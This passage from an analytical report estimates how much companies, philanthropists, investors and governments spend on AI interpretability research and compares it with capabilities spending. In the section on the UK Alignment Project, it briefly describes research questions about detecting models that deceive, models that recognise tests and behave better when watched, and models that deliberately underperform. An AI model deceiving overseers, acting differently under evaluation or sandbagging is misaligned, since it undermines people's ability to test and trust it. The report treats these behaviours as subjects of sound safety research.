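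Requests for proposals also account for only part of this funder's giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, totaling about $400 million, so the technical call's planned budget was about a tenth of the total. Staff usually find grants through their own research instead of open applications. Measuring the funder's support for interpretability would require going through all 226 grants and estimating how much of each went to interpretability.

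### Other funders of interpretability

Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a smaller funder that concentrates on academic science. In 2025 it made 27 AI safety grants totalling $10 million, or about $370,000 each, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its 2026 total at perhaps $20 million. The bulletin also describes the foundation's broader AI programme as more focused on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating capabilities, so the foundation's money can count as spending on either capabilities or research into how AI systems work.

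AI companies contribute to outside research through the AI Safety Fund. Its supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and two other foundations. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The companies' own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over, as its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains, and plans to use the remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent obstacles. The association now controls this money for independent research, and its plan is narrower than an open call for new ideas about how networks represent concepts.

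The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but could soon be one of the largest funders. The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million, based on $130 million in grants announced so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. The programme that would provide this money also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so interpretability researchers would have to compete for the part reserved for model safety.

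| Programme | Sum | Period | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | About $40 million planned | Five months of 2025 | 21 areas, five of them interpretability | Closed in April 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, then perhaps $20 million | 2025, then 2026 | Academic research on AI safety | 27 grants made in 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | What remains of a pooled fund | Since June 2025 | Narrow projects on urgent obstacles | Run by the companies' association |
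| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million recommended | 2025 round | Mostly reducing extinction risk from AI | $6.15 million already paid when announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | Perhaps $250 million | 2026 | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people | $130 million in grants announced by mid-2026 |

None of these programmes is devoted to interpretability. Adding the rows together would mix plans, recommendations and payments, and could count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both support the AI Safety Fund and also give through other channels.

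If we assume that interpretability received 5% to 20% of the 2025 total of about $550 million, it got roughly $28 million to $110 million from these funders. The 2025 call suggests a share towards the upper end for technical research alone, but the total also includes large amounts for policy and for building up the field, which lower the share.

### Donations after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways Anthropic's stock could reach charities.

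The Public Benefit Fund is the largest channel with stock already committed. Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to it, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. There is no timetable for giving any of this away.

Interpretability may get little from the fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. It wants the fund to do other things, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or giving money directly to particular groups of people, with workers who lose income because of AI as the main example. The fund could still make a grant to a university interpretability group, but that is not its stated purpose. Anthropic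 also set the fund up as a company it wholly owns, which leaves it free to change how it gives.

Anthropic's staff are a more likely source of money for the field. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares at a price of $95 each. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes notes that the money could take even longer to reach working charities if it sits in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let donors recommend grants later and have no minimum annual payout.

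The founders' promise is the weakest of the three. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their personal shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait up to a year before selling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* says roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares will go to public purposes. The founders' pledge accounts for nearly half of the value of those shares at the offering price.

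Anthropic's cash commitments are much smaller and so far support other causes. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to recipients including a food bank and a toy programme.

Even a small share of the employees' money would matter to a field this size. At the 23 November price, the pledged and matching shares would be worth about $70 billion. If their holders gave away 10% a year and 1% of those gifts went to interpretability, the field would receive $70 million a year. That is more than the 2025 estimate above that assumes interpretability received a tenth of the funders' total. The 1% is invented, and the true figure could easily be close to zero in the first years. KSL's *Anthropic's record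 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, describes charities in global health and animal welfare preparing for the same donors.

The 10% rate comes from a widely shared model of how AI fortunes might become donations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, used the model in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* to suggest that staff and shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI might give around $40 billion a year. That would require about $400 billion in charitable assets and donors willing to spend them quickly. His estimate was conditional, and one of the conditions, an OpenAI listing in 2026, has already failed.

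Some grant-makers are preparing for an influx of money. Coefficient Giving has opened a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, and is offering a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days with partners. *Project Tailwind* names talent as the main constraint and sets no budget. The call seeks founders instead of proposals on listed topics, so it could produce an interpretability institute or an incident-investigation body, and its effect on interpretability will depend on who applies. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a similar effort by a smaller grant-maker, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one that makes fast, early-stage grants. EA Funds expects a great deal of philanthropic money to enter a field with too few organisations to use it.

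### Goodfire, and why a funding round is not a research budget

Investors have also begun to fund interpretability. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the other investors. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Eric Schmidt among the other participants.

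Goodfire's main product at the time of the first round was Ember, an interpretability platform it was developing with customers. The commercial idea is that a business that can see inside a model can also correct or improve it. Goodfire now presents interpretability as a way to design models as well as understand them. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes the second round as funding for the platform.

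Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, based on the profits they hope it will make. It doesn't measure research spending. If the valuation includes the new money, investors paid $150 million for 12% of the company, and the other $1.1 billion is not cash available for research.

Goodfire's $150 million has to last until the company makes a profit or raises more. According to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), Goodfire planned to spend it on product development as well as frontier research. If the money lasted two years and half went to research, the annual research budget would be $37.5 million. If it lasted three years and a third went to research, the budget would be about $17 million. Leaving out research that mainly improves customers' models would lower both figures.

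These estimates could also be too low, because Goodfire can pay for research out of sales and may still have had money from the first round when it raised the second. At $17 million a year, Goodfire would be spending well above the $6.3 million that the equal-split calculation gives for interpretability under Open Philanthropy's call, the philanthropic call that described the subject most fully.

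Grants and private investment are poor substitutes for each other. Goodfire's investors need its discoveries to become something customers will buy, and the company has a reason to keep its most valuable methods private. A foundation can pay for a benchmark that everyone uses, or for an attempt to show that a popular method does not work. Grants remain the more natural source of funding for such projects, even if investors come to supply more of the total.

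### Dependence on AI fortunes

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total in *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56% in 2026, even though its AI safety giving is likely to rise to $1 billion, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are growing faster. This diversification gives researchers more alternatives if one funder rejects their proposal, but the wealth behind several of these funders depends on the same industry.

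The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends heavily on OpenAI. Coefficient Giving draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. KSL reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This addresses one conflict of interest, but how much the nonprofit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price.

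Anthropic's first days on the stock market showed how quickly those amounts can change. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. A gift of 100,000 shares would have fallen from $11.2 million to $8.8 million, a loss large enough to pay several researchers for a year. TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Canelakes calculates that this value had fallen by $12 billion by the close on 23 November, more than twenty times what all the funders in the bulletin gave to AI safety in 2025.

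Falling share prices would probably reduce AI companies' research budgets as well as grants for interpretability, so the ratio of interpretability spending to capabilities spending might change less than either amount. Models already in use would still need examining, however, and if an interpretability group lost its grant and broke up after a bad year, the team's experience would be lost.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff also put researchers' independence at risk. A researcher who depends on them may hesitate to publish a finding that damages Anthropic, or may choose questions that the company's interpretability team considers interesting, even if the donors never interfere. No such case has been documented among these funders, but the concern grows as more of the field's money comes from people who own shares in the companies under study.

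More donors will not necessarily mean more people deciding what to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient Giving now runs separate funds for areas such as AI safety that outside donors can join. An Anthropic engineer with little time to assess research proposals might reasonably use one. The money would then come from a new donor, but the same grant-makers would choose the projects, with the same preferences about which research areas to prioritize.

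Charities close to the effective altruism movement, which directs donations to the causes it judges most effective, have reason to take this risk seriously, because Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's main financial backers before he went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees a large role for mid-sized donors. An interpretability group can protect itself with a cash grant that covers several years, or a reserve large enough to outlast a fall in the market. Anthropic's employees can fund little of either with shares they cannot yet sell.

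## Government research programmes

Public research budgets do not rise and fall with AI companies' share prices, so they could provide steadier funding for a field that depends on donors whose wealth comes from AI. However, public money is slow to reach researchers, and spending on research is hard to separate from spending on testing. Between 2018 and 2022, the main US federal funder of academic computer science spent about 2% of its AI money on interpretability. A federal programme that the White House called for in July 2025 still had no active projects in late August 2026. The UK spends about £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute, which tests AI models as well as doing research. No government appears to publish a separate figure for research into how AI systems work.

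### From an appropriation to a research team

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a new research priority gets federal funding in the United States. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, names strategic priorities for AI research in a national plan. The Office of Management and Budget can then instruct agencies to align their budgets with that plan. The agencies write budget requests, Congress reviews them and appropriates money, and the agencies open grant programmes.

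Interpretability research can miss out on funding at any of these stages. A mention in a strategic plan provides no money, and when Congress funds an agency's AI research in general, the agency's staff decide how much goes to interpretability. Announcements and budget requests are therefore weak evidence of spending. Awards are better evidence, but finding out what they funded requires reading each one.

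Governments also support research by sharing equipment. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and educators access to data and computing power, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). An interpretability team that gets computing power this way may need only a small grant for salaries, so grant totals alone understate public spending on its work.

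### What the NSF funded between 2018 and 2022

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* examines individual awards from the NSF's computing directorate over five fiscal years. It estimates that interpretability and explainability received about 2% of the directorate's AI funding, with no substantial growth over the period.

The analysts searched the NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 awards a year. They kept the search wide to avoid missing AI grants, so it also returned many awards that had little to do with AI. They drew 100 awards at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and gave each award a main research direction and sometimes a second or third. They excluded awards unrelated to AI at this stage.

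Robustness, or keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions, received about 6% of the AI funding, and fairness received about 2%. Research on protecting private data grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. These subjects and interpretability together usually received 10% to 15% of the total. Counting every project with at least a partial focus on one of them raises the figure to about 18%.

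The sample is small for measuring a share as low as 2%. If all 500 sampled awards had concerned AI and been the same size, ten would have been for interpretability, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 3.6%. The real uncertainty is greater because the analysts discarded unrelated awards, leaving fewer than 500, and because one large grant can outweigh several small ones. The analysts also warn that the sorting relied on individual judgement.

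The analysts also define interpretability broadly. They include new training methods that produce more readable models, and their example of an interpretability project is finding which features of a résumé raise its score in a ranking algorithm. Researchers could do that by changing the résumé and watching the score, without examining the algorithm's internal computations. The share for interpretability in the narrower sense was therefore probably below 2%. Research into how AI systems work could have received a larger share overall, because the study has no category for the theory of why networks generalise, and the analysts may have counted such work as capabilities research.

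The NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI research and development, including about $20 million on programmes focused on trustworthy AI. If the whole agency had spent the same share of its AI money on interpretability as the computing directorate did, that would have come to about $16 million a year. This estimate is more likely too high than too low, because the other directorates mostly fund other sciences and have less reason to support interpretability.

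The study is now dated, because fiscal year 2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the models researchers were then trying to explain were far smaller than today's. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the NSF should create larger programmes for trustworthy AI because industry has too little incentive to do the work. This argument has weakened for interpretability, since Anthropic and Goodfire both expect to make money from what they learn, but it still holds for work that no company can sell.

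### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a development programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research agency, would lead the programme with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The plan's rationale, as reported by Breaking Defense, was that developers often cannot explain a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan also proposed hackathons open to outside experts.

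The programme is called AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA published the resulting list of research challenges in *AI Forge* (2026) that June, eleven months after the Action Plan, and intends to revise it every six months.

Five of the fifteen challenges come under interpretability, which NSF says should move from explanations in routine settings towards "operational interpretability". The challenge closest to mechanistic interpretability is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. Another is to automate explanations for different kinds of user, with continuous checks because a fluent explanation may be false. For agents, the challenge is to explain a whole sequence of plans and actions. A team could do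 this by reading the model's activations or just by keeping better logs.

The other two challenges fall outside interpretability as defined here. One is to trace failures in long interactions without access to the model's internals. The other is to judge whether scientific results produced by AI are correct, which does not explain how the AI reached them. At most three of the fifteen challenges therefore concern models' internal workings.

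DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, describes projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. DARPA expects to make "several" awards annually. GovSignals, whose software runs the programme's forum, says on its website, *About AI Forge*, that the organisers limited first-cycle projects to $1.5 million each, including overhead. If a university charges overhead at 50% of direct costs, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for salaries, students and travel. Computing costs are separate and have no fixed ceiling.

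Eight awards a year at the $1.5 million limit would cost $12 million. If the money were split evenly across challenges, the fifth going to those about models' internals would be $2.4 million, plus computing. The number of awards and the even split are assumptions, but tripling that amount would still give only about $7 million a year, close to the estimate for interpretability under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

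The selection process will affect that share. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice to researchers, says that universities' answers to the June request would inform the first call for abstracts. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Administrators at a university with strong groups in both interpretability and cybersecurity must choose between them, which influences the programme's balance before reviewers see any proposals.

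Riverside Research, which administers the awards, passes the abstracts to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates the contracts. Winning teams have twelve months to do the work and demonstrate the results. This schedule suits a team extending an existing method better than one that wants to spend a year finding out whether a new idea makes sense, although teams can apply again in later cycles.

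Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to join. National laboratories cannot participate. Teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which would let other laboratories build on it.

DARPA also promises universities access to "frontier-scale compute and models". In the first cycle this means cloud services, and applicants must estimate how much computing power or how many model credits they need. Credits that only buy a model's answers would help teams studying its behaviour, but would be nearly useless for interpretability research that needs its activations.

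Progress so far has been in planning. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and by late August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no open challenges and no active projects. In October, DARPA still stated on its *AI Forge* page that the programme would establish the forum. The first application round appears to have closed by late August, so awards could follow soon.

DARPA also funds related work, such as CLARA, a programme on high-assurance AI. CLARA combines predictive analytics with rule-based reasoning, according to *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Such systems might be easier to check than a language model, but building them does not explain how existing models work, so CLARA's budget does not belong in the total.

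### Shared access to a model's internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric, led from Northeastern University, is the most specialised public infrastructure for interpretability in the United States. The NSF awarded it $9 million in 2024. It lets researchers experiment on the internals of large models without owning the machines to run them or, in principle, receiving a copy of the parameters.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, describe a system for studying a model that stays on a secure server. A researcher writes code that specifies which of the model's internal calculations to inspect or change, and sends it to the server, where it runs alongside the model. The server returns the results but not the model's parameters. The model's owner can monitor what people run and limit how much they download,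 which makes the model harder to copy.

To test the earlier Dallas example, a researcher could replace the activations for "Texas" with those for "California" while the model answers, and see whether "Austin" changes to "Sacramento". A normal chat service could not support this experiment because it only accepts and returns text.

Sharing also saves money, because an advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If forty university groups each bought one for $300,000, they would spend $12 million, more than the NSF's whole award for the fabric, and many of the servers would sit idle between experiments.

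Bau and McGrath's group asked the government for sustained funding for projects like the fabric, dedicated computing power for interpretability, and a working group on technical standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. They did not name a sum. Bau and McGrath have an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs the fabric and McGrath co-founded Goodfire. Part of the group's case was that researchers were studying the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its own models. OpenAI released reasoning models with downloadable parameters in August 2025, so American researchers now have more to work with. Its most capable models remain closed, and the fabric's design would help with those only if OpenAI agreed to use it.

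### Proposals for Washington

The Federation of American Scientists proposes three changes in its memo on accelerating interpretability. The National Science and Technology Council would make interpretability research a strategic priority, which would prepare the way for Congress to fund it through DARPA, the NSF and others. Agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to find security weaknesses in AI systems and investigate their causes. Government buyers would prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses.

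The memo gives no cost for any of this, but it lists many ways to pay, including grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone makes it. The government would have to specify the product, and there is no agreed measure of how interpretable a model is. The preference in government purchasing has the same weakness, as the memo acknowledges, because agencies would need a ranking of systems that nobody can yet produce. Ordinary grants don't require such a measure and could fund developing one.

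AI Forge is the closest match to the funding proposal and involves the same agencies, but it pays universities and does not create the research agreements with companies that the memo describes. The Action Plan's hackathons overlap with the search for security weaknesses, though explaining a weakness takes further work after it is found.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations on the risk from AI systems that do AI research. None is for interpretability itself. The most relevant is that Congress should give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. CAISI's present budget is about $10 million a year, according to an opinion article in Mint. The think tank cites the America First Policy Institute as recommending $50 million to $100 million.

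Much of the extra money would go on monitoring progress at AI companies, evaluating models and advising officials. The Institute for Progress also proposes letting CAISI contract directly with AI companies to support safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams. Such support could reach interpretability researchers quickly. But companies as rich as Anthropic can already afford the chips, and a subsidy adds nothing if the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. CAISI would need to see what a company usually spends on safety to tell whether the subsidy had funded any additional research.

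The Institute for Progress also wants DARPA and the NSF to fund verification, which means checking how other companies or countries use their AI chips. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. A meter that distinguishes training from customer use would help enforce an agreement, but it would not show how the model reaches its answers. The think tank suggests funding the scientific work through X-Labs, an NSF initiative that already has $1.5 billion over ten years. That averages $150 million a year for many kinds of technical problems, with nothing set aside for interpretability.

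The think tank also proposes a highly secure data centre where the government could hold and test sensitive models. It cites cost estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. The proposal does not include interpretability experiments, but the data centre could also host them for models whose owners refuse to release them. Adding this use would probably cost much less than building a separate facility.

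| Proposal | Who would act | Cost given | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make interpretability a strategic priority and fund it | White House, Congress, DARPA, NSF | None | AI Forge covers part |
| Research agreements on security weaknesses | Agencies, AI companies, interpretability organisations | None | Hackathons in the Action Plan overlap with it |
| Prefer interpretable AI when buying | Federal agencies | None | No agreed ranking to apply |
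| Expand CAISI | Congress | At least $84 million a year | Proposed |
| Fund verification research | DARPA, NSF | None | Proposed; X-Labs money could support it |

### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, according to Mint. The newspaper reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million. At that rate, the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, which suggests that it is meant to cover the annual budget for several years.

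At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million. The $84 million proposed for CAISI would therefore raise the American agency's funding to roughly the level of the British one's.

The annual figure for AISI is still a poor estimate of British spending on understanding AI because it combines testing with research into how models work. Testers measure what a model can do, for example by asking it for help with a cyberattack and recording how far it gets. Researchers look for the internal computations behind a model's answers to try to explain them. The total would not show even a tenfold difference between the two budgets.

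The Alignment Project is a research grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the total was more than £27 million, part of it from companies and foundations. Interpretability is one of several subjects eligible for funding.

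AISI gives applicants an unusually specific list of interpretability problems. On lie detection, it asks whether every deceptive answer from a powerful model must use the same internal mechanism. If so, a detector for that mechanism could work on models that do not exist yet. It also asks how to distinguish a model's beliefs from its representation of the user's beliefs, because a probe trained to find one may find the other. A detector could also stop working if developers trained the model against it, since the training might suppress the signal without making the model honest.

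Several topics concern methods that may fail on future models. Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and have known faults, so AISI wants versions that are similarly useful at a fraction of the cost. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it, which would be much harder if models reasoned at length without producing words. One suggestion is to practise on AI systems that play chess better than any human, or that model biology, since their concepts may already be unfamiliar to people.

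A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which would make the results misleading. AISI also wants to know whether researchers can find and suppress the internal representation of "this is a test", or write prompts that do not activate it. It asks a similar question about models that deliberately underperform. AISI notes that no method of intervening on a model's internals has yet proved reliable enough to become a central technique. If one did, the Alignment Project's grants would improve the tests that the rest of AISI's budget pays for.

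AISI also wants methods that use information inside a model to find situations in which it would behave maliciously. Developers could then train the model on those situations before release, making unexpected malicious behaviour less likely afterwards.

### The European Union and China

The European Union funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, a seven-year programme that ends in 2027. Projects on explainable AI are eligible, but funding calls often combine the subject with reliability, fairness or a particular industrial use, so isolating the spending on interpretability would require reading individual grants, as in the NSF study. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, also needs technical evaluations, but these would count as research into how AI systems work only if they investigated why a model behaved as it did.

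China's government plays a larger part because private donors have few ways to support independent research. A 2016 law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and places their work under Communist Party leadership. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public-security authorities oversee this system. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80–90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years a similar share came from inside the country.

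Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total. Health and education together received 62% of donations, while scientific research of every kind received around 10%. A wealthy Chinese donor could fund interpretability research at a university, but supporting a new independent institute would be much harder.

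China's largest AI safety organisations are state-run or state-backed, and safety is only part of their work. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also develops its own family of language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains models and studies their risks. China's counterpart to other countries' national AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed elsewhere and has no staff or budget of its own.

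These arrangements make a Chinese total especially difficult to estimate. Researchers at a state laboratory may study a model's internals with capabilities funding, while their safety colleagues may do no interpretability research. Interpretability was an unusual career choice until recently, and according to an argument published in ChinaTalk, a state-led system makes it harder for young researchers to spend years on ideas that officials do not yet consider important, as some have done at small American nonprofits.

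### Sums and status

In the table, "funded" means a government or agency has committed the money, though the recipients may not have spent it yet. The table gives a multi-year total where that is the only figure available, except for X-Labs, whose ten-year total is shown as an annual average.

| Programme | Annual sum | Share for understanding research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF computing directorate's AI grants, 2018–2022 | Part of the NSF's nearly $800 million for AI | About 2% for interpretability, broadly defined | Awarded; probably almost all spent |
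| AI Forge | No total; first-cycle projects up to $1.5 million each | At most three of fifteen challenges | No active projects in late August 2026 |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million in total, over several years | All | Funded |
| NSF X-Labs | $150 million on average | None reserved | Funded |
| CAISI, present budget | About $10 million | Unknown; mainly testing | Funded |
| CAISI, Institute for Progress plan | At least $84 million | Unspecified | Proposed |
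| Federation of American Scientists' interpretability plan | No cost given | All of the research funding | Proposed; AI Forge covers part |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Unknown; testing and research | Funded |
| UK Alignment Project | More than £27 million in total, partly private | Interpretability is one of several subjects | Funded |
| EU Horizon Europe | No separate figure | Unknown | Funded |
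| Chinese state laboratories | No separate figure | Unknown | Funded |

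## The ratio in money and in people

AI companies, philanthropists, investors and governments probably spend a total of about $460 million a year on research into how AI systems work, though the figure could be as low as $150 million or as high as $1.5 billion. Leading developers spend roughly 70 times the $460 million estimate on research compute. The gap looks smaller in people, where rough headcounts suggest there are 20 to 80 researchers able to work on frontier AI for each interpretability researcher.

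### Adding up the money

The table combines the most recent annual figures for each source of funds, in millions of dollars. Most are from 2025 or 2026.

| Component | Period | Low | Middle | High | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing power | First half of 2026, doubled | 36 | 178 | 534 | How much safety computing goes to understanding research |
| Anthropic's staff | 2025 and 2026 | 40 | 60 | 119 | Size of the team |
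| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No published figure | 19 | 119 | 653 | Everything; scaled from Anthropic |
| Philanthropy | 2025 | 28 | 55 | 110 | Share of AI safety grants |
| Goodfire | From 2026 | 17 | 27 | 38 | How fast it spends, and on what |
| Governments | 2018–2022 and 2025–2026 | 12 | 25 | 45 | Old data; no figures for the EU or China |
| Total | | 152 | 464 | 1,499 | |

Anthropic's computing figures start from the $5.93 billion it spent in half a year on computing for training, research and internal use. The low case assumes that 3% of this went to safety, and that a tenth of the safety share went to research into how AI systems work. The middle case uses Anthropic's measured safety share of 6% and assumes that a quarter of it went to this research. The high case assumes a safety share of 9%, with half of it going to this research.

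The low case assumes 40 staff, the number of people at Anthropic whom *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists under interpretability. The middle case assumes 60, to allow for people missing from that list. The high case assumes 119, the number of safety staff of every kind that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* All three cases assume a cost of $1 million per person per year.

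The row for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is the weakest, because it assumes the two companies together spend a quarter, half or all of what Anthropic spends on computing and staff. Leaving them out would be worse, since Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team. The same headcount gives some support for the upper limit. It lists 45 technical safety staff at the two companies combined, close to Anthropic's 40, and only some of the 45 work on interpretability.

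The figures in the philanthropic row are 5%, 10% and 20% of 2025 AI safety grants, the assumed shares that went to understanding research. The government row combines $8 million to $16 million a year from the NSF with 5%, 10% or 25% of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Only the high case includes AI Forge, at $7 million, because the programme had no active projects in late August.

The table omits several sums to avoid counting money twice. The UK's £27 million Alignment Project overlaps with the budgets of the AI Security Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. The NSF estimate already accounts for the agency's funding of the National Deep Inference Fabric. The table counts philanthropic money when a foundation gives it, so it leaves out the budgets of the nonprofits and university groups that receive that money.

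The low and high totals are the limits of what the evidence allows. Either would be right only if every estimate erred in the same direction, which is unlikely, so a total near the middle is more plausible. AI companies account for 63% of the low total and 87% of the high one, so better data on grants would barely narrow the range. A count of the interpretability projects at one large company would narrow it more.

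### Dividing by three measures of capabilities spending

A total for the whole field should be compared with spending by more than one company. Doubling Anthropic's half-year figure gives about $11.2 billion a year for research compute, after subtracting safety work. Its total costs come to about $23.2 billion a year if computing costs continue at the rate of the first half of 2026 and other costs stay at their 2025 level. The table multiplies both figures by three, as if OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent the same as Anthropic. The capital expenditure figure is what the four big technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

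| Comparison | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing for understanding research, against its $11.2 billion of capabilities research compute | 1 to 310 | 1 to 63 | 1 to 21 |
| All understanding research, against three developers' research compute, $33.5 billion | 1 to 220 | 1 to 72 | 1 to 22 |
| All understanding research, against three developers' total costs, $70 billion | 1 to 460 | 1 to 150 | 1 to 46 |
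| All understanding research, against capital expenditure, $725 billion | 1 to 4,800 | 1 to 1,600 | 1 to 480 |

The ratios range from 1:21 to 1:4,800. Uncertainty about the figure for understanding research accounts for a factor of about ten in the last three rows. Replacing research compute with capital expenditure changes the ratio by a factor of 22.

The first row shows how Anthropic divides its research compute between understanding its models and improving them. In the middle case, understanding them gets a quarter of 6%, or 1.5%, and capabilities get 94%. Both shares come from the same bill, so the ratio doesn't depend on the bill's size. This row is therefore the right one for judging a proposal to reserve a fixed share of computing power.

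Research compute in the second row is the best available denominator for comparing the effort to understand AI with the effort to improve it. The true gap is probably wider than 1 to 72, because Google DeepMind may well use more computing power than Anthropic, and the denominator omits Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. It also omits capabilities researchers' salaries, although the numerator includes salaries for understanding research.

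Total costs are more useful for estimating what developers could afford. A 1% levy on the $70 billion would raise $700 million a year, more than the whole middle estimate. Capital expenditure is useful for questions about the industry's size, such as how much of the AI building boom goes towards understanding its products, but not for claims about research priorities.

### Checking published ratios

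One claim circulating online is that the world spends 10,000 times as much on AI capabilities as on AI safety. The wiki page that makes this claim lists more than $100 billion for capabilities and $250 million to $400 million for safety. $100 billion is only 250 to 400 times the safety figure. With the same safety figure, a ratio of 10,000 would require capabilities spending of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year.

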